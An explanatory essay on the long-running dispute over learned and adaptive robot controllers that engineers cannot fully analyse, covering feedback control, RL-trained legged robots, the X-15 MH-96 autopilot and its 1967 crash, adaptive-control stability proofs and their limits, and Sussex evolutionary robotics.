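# Engineers' objection to learned robot controllers they cannot fully explain, and how the resistance has shifted

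## What a robot controller is, and what the objection says

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands to its motors or control surfaces. Control engineers have traditionally used analytic design, which means deriving the controller from a mathematical model of the machine, so that they could work out how the machine would behave before switching it on. For a learned controller, the designer chooses how to score the machine's performance, and a training process adjusts the numbers inside the controller, usually a neural network, until the score is high. Some engineers object that nobody should build a machine whose control system they cannot design and understand by analysis. Others reply that for many useful tasks nobody knows how to write the controller, so training one and testing it has to be enough. The dispute goes back at least to an adaptive autopilot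 of the 1960s, and it now extends to robots that walk, fly and handle objects.

### Feedback in a car

Cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver sets. The device measures the car's speed, compares it with the set speed and opens or closes the throttle to reduce the difference. It then measures the new speed and adjusts the throttle again, in a loop that engineers call feedback.

Lian (2022), in *Motivating Example of Feedback and Control*, uses round numbers for a car at 65 mph, where one extra degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade takes away 5. If the throttle stays where it was on the level, the car climbs the hill at 60 mph. Suppose instead that the device adds one degree of throttle for each mile per hour the car falls below 65, which it can do without measuring the hill. The hill slows the car by 5 mph and the extra throttle adds back ten times the shortfall *e*,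 so *e* = 5 − 10*e*, and the car ends up 5/11 mph slow, or about 0.45 mph.

A second term removes the remaining error by adding up the shortfall over time and opening the throttle in proportion to the total. The total keeps growing for as long as the car is slow, so the car can settle only at the set speed. In a simulation on Caltech's *Cruise control* page, which accompanies a textbook, a car with this rule reaches the new speed in about five seconds across a threefold range of masses.

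A short calculation shows why the mass matters so little. Mass times acceleration equals engine force minus the forces that hold the car back. Near the set speed, let the engine force be *b* times the throttle angle and let drag grow by *c* for each unit of speed. Let *P* and *I* be the strengths of the two throttle terms. Putting the throttle rule into the force balance gives

*m v″* + (*c* + *bP*) *v′* + *bI v* = *bI r*

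where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *r* the set speed, and the primes mark rates of change. The same equation describes a weight on a damped spring, and *v* settles at *r* whenever the three coefficients on the left are positive. They are positive for every possible mass. A loaded van may swing past the set speed on the way, but it will settle, and nobody has to load a van to find out.

This is a simple stability proof. It assumes that the engine responds at once, the throttle never reaches its limit, and the drag follows the model. If the throttle is delayed, a strong correction can arrive too late and make the speed swing more and more widely.

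### Deriving a controller, or training one

A walking robot has the same loop, but with many more inputs and outputs. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes a locomotion controller that usually runs roughly 50 to 200 times a second. It reads the angles and speeds of the joints and the motion of the body, sometimes with a map of the terrain, and typically sends a target position to each joint. Faster loops in the joints turn those targets into motor currents.

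One way to get such a controller from a model is model predictive control (MPC). The engineer writes equations for how the robot moves. At every step, a computer uses them to predict the near future, looks for the sequence of commands that best meets a set objective, carries out only the first command, and measures again. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, point to an advantage of using a physical model, which is that if it predicts a vehicle's speed, the engineer can write a speed limit directly into the optimization problem. But computing time is limited, because the optimization has to finish before the next command is due. This forces the engineer to simplify the model, which Frey and colleagues say limits robustness on real ground.

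Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the task criterion, a score that training tries to raise. It produces a policy, which maps observations to actions. The policy is usually a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The training program runs the policy, scores what happens and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. Most of the computing happens before the robot is deployed. After that, the robot only has to evaluate the network.

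Miller, Fahmi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, trained a policy of this kind for the Mini-Cheetah, a small four-legged robot at MIT. Thirty-six numbers go in: the angles and speeds of twelve joints, the height and velocities of the body, the user's commands and a clock for the gait. Twelve come out, one position offset per joint. Between them lie three layers of 256 units, which works out at about 144,000 adjustable numbers. The reward has nine terms, and each compares something like joint angle or torque with a reference motion. A term is largest when the match is exact and falls towards zero as the error grows. (The reference motions came from a model-based controller, so the network learned by imitating analytic design.)

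The team trained 4,096 simulated robots at once. It varied the ground friction, added or removed up to 2 kg from the robot's mass, and gave the body sudden pushes. This technique, called domain randomization, is meant to make the policy cope with a real robot that differs from the simulated one. The shortest training runs took under ten minutes on a desktop computer.

Anyone can print out all 144,000 numbers. But unlike the letters in the cruise-control equation, none of them represents a mass or a drag coefficient. A controller is opaque when nobody can explain its behaviour by saying what its parts do.

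### Explanation, prediction and repair

"We don't understand this controller" can mean at least three different things, and much of the argument gets muddled when people slide between them.

The objection can mean that nobody can explain a particular command. An engineer can explain that the cruise control opened the throttle because the car was 3 mph slow. To see why an MPC controller moved a leg, the engineer can look at the motion it predicted and how that motion scored on the cost function. For the Mini-Cheetah's policy, the complete explanation is a very long list of multiplications, which is accurate but tells the engineer almost nothing about why the leg moved.

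It can also mean that nobody can predict what the machine will do in conditions outside the tests. Reiter and colleagues say that RL policies can generalize beyond their training to some extent, but with "hardly any predictable behavior" and few guarantees, while MPC generalizes well where its model stays accurate. However, engineers can put a tight limit on how long a network takes to produce a command. An MPC controller that has to solve a nonlinear optimization may miss its deadline or return no usable answer, even if engineers understand every term in it.

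It can also mean that nobody can find and repair a fault. Miller and colleagues write that a skilled engineer can evaluate and debug model-based controllers directly, and that RL controllers are harder to interpret, design and tune. If a robot gets a heavier battery, an engineer using MPC changes a mass in the model, whereas one using RL may, according to Reiter and colleagues, need a whole new set of training data. Still, retraining is a kind of repair. If a team adds the troublesome condition to the simulation and the fault disappears after retraining, the robot works again even though nobody has located the fault.

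An engineer can have one of these abilities without the other. For example, a proof that a network will always keep a robot upright within some range would let an engineer predict that the robot will stay up without being able to explain a single step.

### The objection

In its strong form the objection runs as follows.

1. Whoever builds a machine answers for its behaviour in conditions that nobody has tested.
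2. Only analysis can establish how the machine will behave in those conditions.
3. Nobody has such an analysis of a learned controller.
4. So nobody should build a machine with a learned controller.

The numbered form is a reconstruction. The software engineer David Parnas comes closest to stating it outright in his 2017 *Communications of the ACM* column, *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, where he writes, "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works." The column is about AI methods in general and covers robot controllers only by implication. It is also more about what to trust and use than about what to build.

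Parnas (2018) states the builder's duty most plainly, in the slides of a talk titled *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone who builds a device for others must know when it is trustworthy and tell the users when it is not. An old story in Parnas's column illustrates this duty. A doctoral student had written an AI program that generated parsers, the components that divide a computer program into its parts. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, thought it a good thesis, but the computer scientist Robert Floyd thought it a bad one because nobody could say which class of grammars the program could handle, which a control engineer would call its operating range.

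Engineers who object argue that only analysis can cover untested conditions, mainly because tests are finite. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training, where networks learn from a finite set of samples but stability has to hold at every point of a continuous range. Trying every combination of just ten values for each of the Mini-Cheetah's 36 inputs would take 10³⁶ trials and still leave gaps between the values. Parnas adds that demonstrators avoid the situations in which their program fails, and that a program that almost always works is dangerous because its users come to depend on it.

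The premise that learned controllers lack an analysis is the most technical, and the one new results could most easily weaken. *React to Surprises* (2025) states that the standard black-box policy, which builds in no prior knowledge of the machine, cannot guarantee stability. According to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), the traditional stability conditions for linear systems do not directly apply to neural controllers. Deciding whether such a system settles is in general NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron, so no known method stays fast on all cases as the systems get larger.

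That describes the general problem, and particular networks can be easier. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces an MPC controller with a network and keeps the safety and stability guarantees, provided that the network's commands stay close enough to the original's. If the disturbances are random, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. For walking robots, Frey and colleagues still call the certification of control policies an open problem, and they see a substantial gap between what the robots can do and what anyone can prove about them. The objector's premise is about learned controllers as a class, and it fits some certified networks poorly, though it describes many walking policies well.

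The conclusion also depends on the builder having had a choice. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which concerns AI in general, stresses that engineers decide what goes into a machine, rather than having to work out how to control one they found already built, and that they can turn down methods that guarantee they will not understand the result. Parnas's own rule, which leaves learning a small role, is that engineers should use physics and mathematics to guarantee correctness, and collected data to improve performance.

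People often use the same name for a weaker claim, that nobody should put a learned controller to safety-critical use without guarantees. Someone who holds this view can welcome learned controllers in a laboratory, in a toy, or behind a fence. They might also accept one in a more dangerous job if a run-time monitor, a simple and checkable component, overrides it near a safety limit. The strong objection is to building the controller at all, so none of these conditions satisfies it. Parnas's column has passages that fit either claim. It supports the weaker one when it calls AI methods least risky where a wrong answer is acceptable and urges hesitation where the answer matters. But a later reply to a reader's letter, published in *Communications of the ACM* under *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, says without any such exception that programs designed by AI methods, and not based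 on solid mathematical models, will be untrustworthy.

### The reply

The other side's case also fits into a short list.

1. For many useful tasks, nobody can write the controller.
2. People can nevertheless state what counts as success, and measure it.
3. So it is enough to search for a controller that succeeds and then test it.

In 1992, researchers at the University of Sussex argued along these lines for evolving robot controllers. Some of the evidence for the first premise comes from Parnas, who recalls early AI courses in which students asked people how they told an "8" from a "B". People could read the characters, but the rules they proposed failed whenever anyone programmed them. Parnas also notes that runners keep their balance without knowing how. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), which aims to provide guarantees, likewise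 grants that training can find policies that are hard to produce with classical design.

Parnas draws a different lesson from the same stories, which is to change the task. A research laboratory once tried to build a robot that could pick tools out of a heap in a box, but its vision software could not find them. So the engineers had the workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it in the box and recorded where it lay. Some robot makers can also change the task. Frey and colleagues observe that many of today's factory jobs for humanoids are on flat floors and need no advanced mobility. It is harder to see how to change the task for a robot that has to search a collapsed building.

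Stating what counts as success takes more work than the second premise suggests. Frey and colleagues report that RL often requires extensive reward tuning before a robot walks acceptably, and that an obvious criterion, such as keeping to a commanded speed, can prevent the robot from learning to jump a gap. Miller and colleagues found that their policies did not follow the reference motion at all until the researchers had set how sharply each reward term decreased as error grew.

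A further question is whether testing is enough. In 1996 Whitby wrote that we can test neural networks and evolved programs and know that they work, but will typically never know exactly how (quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*). Whitby meant this as a warning about safety. Defenders of learned controllers can agree with the statement and still deny that it is a reason to stop, as long as the tests resemble the conditions of use. Domain randomization similarly assumes, as Reiter and colleagues state, that the real machine and its surroundings fall within the range of the simulated ones. An engineer who relies on it therefore needs to know what conditions the robot will meet, and has to answer much the same question that Floyd asked about the parser program.

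## The X-15's self-adjusting autopilot and the demand for proof

In the 1960s NASA flew the third X-15, a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. Its autopilot, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96, changed its own settings in flight and was supposed to need little advance knowledge of the conditions it would meet. The autopilot flew 65 times, mostly with good results. On the last flight, on 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

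### Gain at the edge of oscillation

An X-15 flight went from dense air to near vacuum and back in about twelve minutes. In dense air a small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply, but at the top of the climb the same movement does almost nothing. A controller multiplies an error by a number, called the gain, to give a command. (The cruise control's gain was one degree of throttle per mile per hour.) A fixed gain works poorly when the tail's effect changes this much. Engineers can work out a suitable gain for each speed and height in advance and store the results as a schedule, but the MH-96 did not use one.

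NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how. The pilot used the stick to command a rate of rotation, and a simple electronic model calculated how an ideal aircraft would reach it. The autopilot multiplied the difference between the ideal rate and the measured one by the gain, and moved the tail accordingly. If the gain is high enough, the aircraft follows the model closely however thin the air, but if it is too high, the corrections overshoot and the loop starts to oscillate.

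The MH-96 raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared. A filter passed only signals near the frequency at which the loop tended to oscillate, and a circuit compared their size with a fixed reference. A motor lowered the gain if the oscillation was too large and raised it if the oscillation was too small. Engineers called the gain at the verge of instability the critical gain.

This worked rather well. At one point the aircraft flew with an experimental coating that made one side of its tail an inch thicker than the other, and the handling did not change. In a simulator, engineers altered the aerodynamics until nobody could fly the aircraft unaided, but with the MH-96 it still handled acceptably. Pilots rated it about the same in dense air as the other two X-15s, which had fixed-gain systems, but they clearly preferred the MH-96 outside the atmosphere and during entry. According to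 a pilot's assessment in the NASA report, it left time to check the instruments and even for "sightseeing".

Other pilots were warier. Thompson and Welsh report in their 1970 paper, *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, that pilots tended to distrust adaptive systems at first and sometimes felt that the system was flying the aircraft. Some came to trust the systems with experience, while others went back to distrusting them after a bad flight. But most of the odd handling that pilots complained about came from the stick commanding a rate of rotation, which it could also have done in a fixed-gain system.

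The gain was seldom at the critical value. Turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and the pilot's stick movements all contained some of the frequency that the filter passed, and they pushed the gain down. In the atmosphere this hardly mattered, because even the lowest gain gave acceptable handling. Too high a gain was more dangerous. A very large signal could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation, and the gain then rose past the critical value until the tail surfaces were swinging at their top speed. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch was using all their available movement.

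The MH-96 was an adaptive controller, not a trained network, and engineers could explain what each part did. It belongs in this dispute because its designers never chose the gains it flew with. They wrote a rule that adjusted the gain to the conditions of each flight. Knowing what each part did was not enough to predict the aircraft's behaviour, which would have required analysing the rule, the aircraft and the disturbances together.

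### Flight 3-65

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timed account of the last flight. All three also helped write NASA's later review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), which calls the accident the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

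One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The noise lowered the autopilot's gains. This would have been harmless lower in the atmosphere, but near the top of its climb the X-15 steered with small rockets. The MH-96 turned them on when its gain rose to 90% of maximum and off when it fell to 60%, because a high gain normally meant thin air. With noise holding the gain down, Thompson and Welsh write, the rockets stayed off for most of the coast over the top, and Adams had no cockpit indication of this.

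The nose had meanwhile begun to drift to the right. Adams had switched the main attitude display to a mode pilots used only occasionally, which showed different information. About three minutes after launch, he took manual control of the rockets. His corrections were consistent with reading the display as if it were in its usual mode, and seem to have turned the aircraft further off course. At about 240,000 feet it was flying sideways and went into a spin.

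Half a minute after Adams reported the spin, the aircraft came out of it into an inverted dive. Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation had masked the signals that normally lowered the gains, so every gain had climbed to its maximum. The pitch gain should have come down as the air got denser, but it stayed high. The tail surfaces began to swing back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, which left Adams without effective control in pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft started to break up.

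Barshi and colleagues attribute the accident to several causes. Management had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment before it went on the aircraft. Neither the aircraft's design nor the ground controllers alerted Adams to the control problem, although the controllers had seen their data turn erratic a minute after launch. Fifteen seconds after Adams reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, the flight controller told him, "You are looking real good." Barshi and colleagues think Adams would very likely have survived if the ground had aborted the mission when the malfunctions became clear. They also think he forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control under an extremely heavy workload, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise stress that power and instrument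 failures shaped the pilot's decisions, and that there were oversights in the cockpit's design.

The autopilot did not start the accident, but Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation it induced tore the aircraft apart. Thompson and Welsh list other contributors, such as the shared tail surfaces, but still write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. It had functioned as designed, but the designers had not foreseen this combination of events.

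Thompson and Welsh also doubted that the aircraft had needed an adaptive system, because the fixed-gain X-15s handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. This weakens any argument that the MH-96 was justified because nobody could write the controller, since engineers had written the one flying in the other two aircraft.

### A proof, and what a short delay does to it

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes another early rule for adaptive control, the MIT rule of 1958, which keeps adjusting a setting in the direction that reduces the error. This is gradient descent, which researchers were also using at the time to train pattern recognizers. Adaptive control is so closely linked to learned controllers that a 1992 paper was titled *Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control*.

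The MIT rule could make a machine unstable, especially when there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. So from 1963 on, several researchers looked for adjustment rules that came with a stability proof. This search began before Adams's last flight, but the MH-96 did not benefit from it. As Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky point out in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), the MH-96 had no analytical proof of stability, and the crash drew attention to this. Engineers came to expect such a proof from anyone proposing a self-adjusting controller.

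The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves a bit like stored energy. It is zero at the state the engineer wants and positive elsewhere. If it can never increase, the machine cannot stray arbitrarily far from that state, and the engineer knows this without calculating its motion.

A small example shows the method. Suppose an error *x* obeys

*x′* = *ax* + *u*

where *u* is the command and *a* is a number nobody knows. If *a* is positive, the error grows when left alone. Let the command be *u* = −*kx*, and let the controller raise its own gain *k* by the rule *k′* = *γx*², where *γ* is a positive constant. The gain then climbs for as long as there is any error. Define

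*V* = *x*²/2 + (*k* − *k\**)²/(2*γ*)

where *k\** is any fixed number larger than *a*. The controller never uses *k\**, which appears only in the proof. The rate of change of *V* is

*V′* = *x x′* + (*k* − *k\**) *k′*/*γ* = (*a* − *k*)*x*² + (*k* − *k\**)*x*² = (*a* − *k\**)*x*²

The terms in *k* cancel, and the remainder is never positive because *k\** exceeds *a*. So *V* cannot increase, and *x* and *k* both stay bounded. The gain can only rise, by the running total of *x*². Since the gain is bounded, that total must be finite, and the error shrinks to zero.

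With *a* = 1, *γ* = 1, an initial error of 1 and an initial gain of 0, the error grows to about 1.41 as the gain reaches 1. The error then shrinks toward zero while the gain levels off near 2.41. The controller does not need the value of *a*, and the proof covers every value of *a* and every starting point.

Now set *a* = 0, which ought to be an easier case, and let each command take *T* seconds to act:

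*x′*(*t*) = −*k x*(*t* − *T*)

If *k* is held fixed and the delay is a quarter of an oscillation, the corrections arrive at just the wrong time and keep the oscillation going. This happens when *kT* = π/2. The loop is stable only below that value, so with a delay of a tenth of a second, *k* must stay below about 15.7.

The adaptation rule has no such ceiling. A noisy sensor keeps the measured error from staying at zero, and because the rule squares the error, the noise can only push the gain up. Suppose *γ* = 1 and noise keeps the measured error at a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.1. The gain then rises by 0.01 a second, going from 2 to 15.7 in about 23 minutes. For most of that time the machine would seem to be working. Once the gain passes the limit, the oscillation grows and drives the gain up faster still. Halving the noise makes the gain take about four times as long to reach the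 limit, but doesn't stop it from getting there.

The algebra is correct, but the proof assumed that commands act at once and that the sensor reads *x* exactly, and neither is true of the second machine. The delay replaces *x*² in *V′* with the product *x*(*t*)*x*(*t* − *T*), so the terms in *k* no longer cancel.

### The Rohrs counterexample

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, and three colleagues made this point against adaptive control in general. Theorists had just published a series of stability proofs for adaptive controllers. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) states that the proofs shared a very restrictive assumption. The designer had to know the machine's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect.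 Real machines always have some fast behaviour the model leaves out, such as a part that flexes or an actuator that takes time to move. They also pick up disturbances, such as mains hum.

The team simulated a machine that behaved mostly like a single slow lag, the kind the controller was designed for. Behind it they added two fast, well-damped lags that its design left out. The controller adjusted two numbers, one that multiplied the command and one that multiplied the measured output.

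They first gave it a command that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency the machine's response lagged by half a cycle, so corrections meant to reduce the error added to it. Within a 20-second run, the output and the gains grew until the system went unstable. A command oscillating at 8 radians per second did not cause this. But when the team held the command constant and added a disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle while one of the gains kept drifting, and the system went unstable several hundred seconds later. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect. Reducing the disturbance only delayed the failure, and the time to failure grew with the inverse square of the disturbance's size, as in the small example above.

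Disturbances worried Rohrs and colleagues most, because engineers can avoid troublesome commands but cannot control disturbances. In a 1983 version of the paper, they concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". In the milder 1985 version, they limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published, applied to machines with unmodelled dynamics, and acknowledged that commands with enough variation at low frequencies might keep the gains from drifting. They still recommended adaptive control only where engineers can guarantee stability, perhaps by switching to a known backup controller or adding other "safety nets", a category that includes run-time monitors.

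In a friendly commentary printed after the paper, Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, credited Rohrs with prompting much of the work on robustness and suggested that a controller should stop adapting when its signals carry too little information. Engineers have also limited the gain directly. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that, for a simple machine with a class of hidden dynamics that includes those in the counterexample, keeping the adapted gain within set limits keeps the whole system bounded whatever the command.

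In the small example, this would mean capping *k* at, say, 10. The loop then tolerates any delay up to about 0.157 seconds. The engineer no longer has to assume that there is no delay, but does have to know that the delay is shorter than this and that *a* is small enough for a gain of 10 to handle.

After Rohrs, engineers who were offered a stability proof learned to ask what it assumed. This qualifies the objectors' premise that only analysis can cover untested conditions, because a proof covers them only if the machine satisfies its assumptions. Someone still has to measure the delay to check that it is below 0.157 seconds. Analysis reduces the testing engineers have to do but cannot replace it entirely.

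### Redesigning the autopilot

Forty years after the crash, Dydek and colleagues asked what would have happened if the X-15 had carried a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof. They built a computer model of the aircraft and reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions. Eighty seconds into the simulated flight, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80% to represent the electrical disturbance.

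With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and fell into a spin, and the autopilot's gain system began to oscillate. Much of this resembles the real accident. Unlike in Adams's flight, however, the simulated wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive, and the aircraft never came out of the spin.

The replacement combined a conventional controller, designed at ten points along the planned path, with an adaptive part that adjusted further settings to keep the aircraft behaving like a reference model. When a tail surface reached the limit of its movement, the controller estimated how much of the error came from that limit and did not adapt to that share of it. The adaptation rule also kept the adjustable settings bounded. In normal flight, the replacement did about as well as the MH-96. With the damaged tail surface,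 it completed the manoeuvre and kept much of its performance, although the controls spent long stretches at or near their limits.

From this they conclude that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights "would have been performed safely, without incident". The simulation does not support a claim that broad. It tested one kind of failure on one planned path, and the team had chosen its ten design points along that same path. The actual disturbance lowered the gains rather than disabling a tail surface. The lower gains switched off the steering rockets, which the simulated aircraft did not have. The description of the model includes a limit on how far the tail surfaces can move but none on how fast, whereas the real ones were moving at their top speed in the seconds before the breakup. No change to the control law would have fixed the display or made the ground controllers abort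 the flight.

The study does show that a controller with a proof can survive a failure that defeats a reconstructed MH-96. In a later journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky say more cautiously that the interaction between aircraft and autopilot "might have led" to the crash.

The new proof has conditions too. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, show that the closed-loop system stays bounded if the commands it follows vary slowly enough. Proving that the system stays bounded also does not show how much margin it has. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, the master's thesis behind the redesign, says the main practical obstacle to using adaptive controllers in aircraft was that nobody could show analytically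 that they had enough margin against delays, disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. The thesis offers numerical ways to calculate such margins. Certifying learned functions in aircraft now raises a problem similar to the obstacle Dydek describes.

Newer theorems tend to include an explicit limit on modelling error. One in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) applies to adaptive controllers that use a neural network as their model, and holds if the mismatch between the network and the real machine stays below a threshold. A larger network may reduce the mismatch, but it can also lower the threshold, so an engineer who improves the model may end up with a weaker guarantee.

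## Evolved robot controllers and circuits at Sussex

The designers of the X-15's autopilot used an automatic rule to set its gains, but they designed the rest of the controller themselves. In the early 1990s a group at the University of Sussex proposed leaving nearly all of the controller to an automatic search. The designer would choose a criterion for the task, and a process modelled on natural selection would search for a neural network that scored well on it. Researchers call this approach evolutionary robotics.

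### The case against designing by hand

Engineers usually split a robot's controller into parts, such as perception, planning and action, and build each part separately. A group at MIT split it by behaviour instead, wiring a simple behaviour from sensor to motor and adding more complex ones on top. In both designs, the parts affect one another. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, argued that nobody can easily foresee all these effects, and that the difficulty can grow with the number of possible interactions rather than the number of parts. Five parts form 10 possible pairs and twenty parts form 190, not counting interactions among three or more parts.

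The Sussex researchers suspected that hand design was already near its limit for real robots doing useful work, and proposed evolving the controller instead. They favoured networks with feedback loops and delays between units, which are harder to analyse than networks whose signals only run forwards. This did not worry them much, because with an evolutionary approach, they wrote, "it may not be necessary to analyse how it works", as long as one can assess how good the resulting behaviour is.

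Hand design could still work despite the number of interactions, because an engineer can choose a design in which most pairs of parts barely affect each other. A year later, the group was more cautious in its journal article *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, 1993), writing that manual design "should not be ruled out entirely".

Their first experiments used a simulation of a real Sussex robot, a cylinder with two driven wheels, a castor and six touch sensors. The loop went like this:

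1. A program writes 40 random strings of characters. Each string describes a network, including its units, their thresholds and the connections between them.
2. The program builds each network and lets it drive the simulated robot several times through an office with walls, pillars and doorways.
3. It measures how far the robot gets from its starting point in a fixed time, and takes the worst of the runs as the network's score.
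4. It picks parents, favouring high scorers, and makes new strings by joining pieces of two parents' strings and changing about one bit at random.
5. It goes back to the second step with the new strings, and stops after 50 generations.

In the early generations, most robots sat still or got into messy collisions. By the end, after about 2,000 networks had been tried, the best ones drove straight at full speed in open space and turned when they met an obstacle.

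On a harder task, which rewarded the robot for the area its path enclosed, the team compared scoring each network by the average of its runs with scoring it by its worst run. Scoring by the average produced robots that did better on average, but their worst runs were very poor. Scoring by the worst run brought the worst and average results much closer together. An engineer worried mainly about failures would score by the worst run, though an untested run could still be worse.

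### Two networks taken apart

Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) published *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* five months after suggesting that analysis might be unnecessary. They called such work an essential step away from treating evolved networks as "magical black boxes".

The simulated robot now had two light sensors, and it moved in a bare circular arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. Its score was

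*E* = Σ exp(−*s* |*r*(*t*)|²)

where *r*(*t*) is the robot's position relative to the centre at time *t*, the sum runs over the whole test, and *s* is a constant that makes the score negligible near the walls. A robot at the exact centre earns 1 at every moment. The formula does not mention light, so nothing in it told the robots to use their sensors. The team evolved eight separate populations of 60 for 100 generations and examined the best network from each of the two most successful.

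Both networks drove the robot to the centre and kept it there. One had its light sensors 6 degrees either side of the robot's centre line and spun the robot on the spot when it arrived. The other had them 60 degrees either side, used only the right-hand one, and drove the robot backwards.

To explain the spinning robot, the researchers deleted the units that could not affect the motors, recorded the activity of the others during a run, and removed those that stayed inactive. They also switched off the simulated noise, which nobody can do with a living nervous system. In the small remaining network, one unit worked as a switch. While plenty of light reached the sensors, it blocked the units that made the robot spin, so the robot kept travelling. At the centre, the dark walls filled more of the view, so less light reached the sensors and the robot began to spin.

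The team used this explanation to predict a failure. The light at the centre depends on the ratio of the walls' height to the floor's width, and both networks had evolved in an arena of one size. Cliff and colleagues therefore concluded that both controllers depended on that ratio, and began varying the arena's dimensions in later work. Objectors say the purpose of analysis is to find untested conditions that matter, as the team did here by looking inside the networks.

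However, the spinning robot's network had only fifteen units, and researchers now use other methods on the far larger networks in modern robots. *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines* (Cliff and Noble, 1997) discusses how hard it is to identify internal representations in evolved vision systems.

### Day, night and simulated accidents

The group next moved from simulation to a physical robot that hung from a frame and used a real camera. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, evolved populations of 30 controllers at about an hour and a half per generation. Controllers that worked well in daylight did not work well at night under artificial light, and vice versa. Each evaluation had lasted perhaps three minutes, so no controller had to cope with the change from day to night, and one that relied on the brightness of the afternoon scored as well as one that didn't.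 The team shielded the equipment from daylight and planned to vary the lighting within each trial.

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) describes this problem in general terms for simulations. Every simulation contains some details with no real-world counterpart, and a controller that relies on them will probably fail on a real robot. Jakobi's remedy was to model only the features the task needs and to vary everything else so much that a controller relying on it cannot score reliably. Controllers evolved in such a simulation then steered the real Sussex robot towards a triangle rather than a square in very noisy conditions. Domain randomization uses a similar idea.

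### Thompson's tone detector

Adrian Thompson, another Sussex researcher, evolved electronic circuits on a real chip instead of simulating them. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 cells. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the hundred cells did and which neighbours it took signals from.

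The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than a hundred thousand times longer. Many people thought it couldn't be done.

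A computer loaded each of 50 candidate circuits onto the chip in turn and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. It then added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

| *k*₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

The two constants are nearly equal, and Thompson set them so that a circuit that only passed its input to its output would score zero. The bars take the absolute value of the difference, so either tone could be the one that gave 5 volts. Thompson had earlier tried checking only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a logical 1, but evolution made no progress, so the scoring had to give credit for very small improvements.

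Testing a circuit on ten half-second bursts took five seconds, a generation took a little over four minutes, and 5,000 generations took more than two weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input, and by generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100.

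Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 of the hundred mattered. Several of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit work less well. Fixing one of them made it much worse, even though that cell's logic output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

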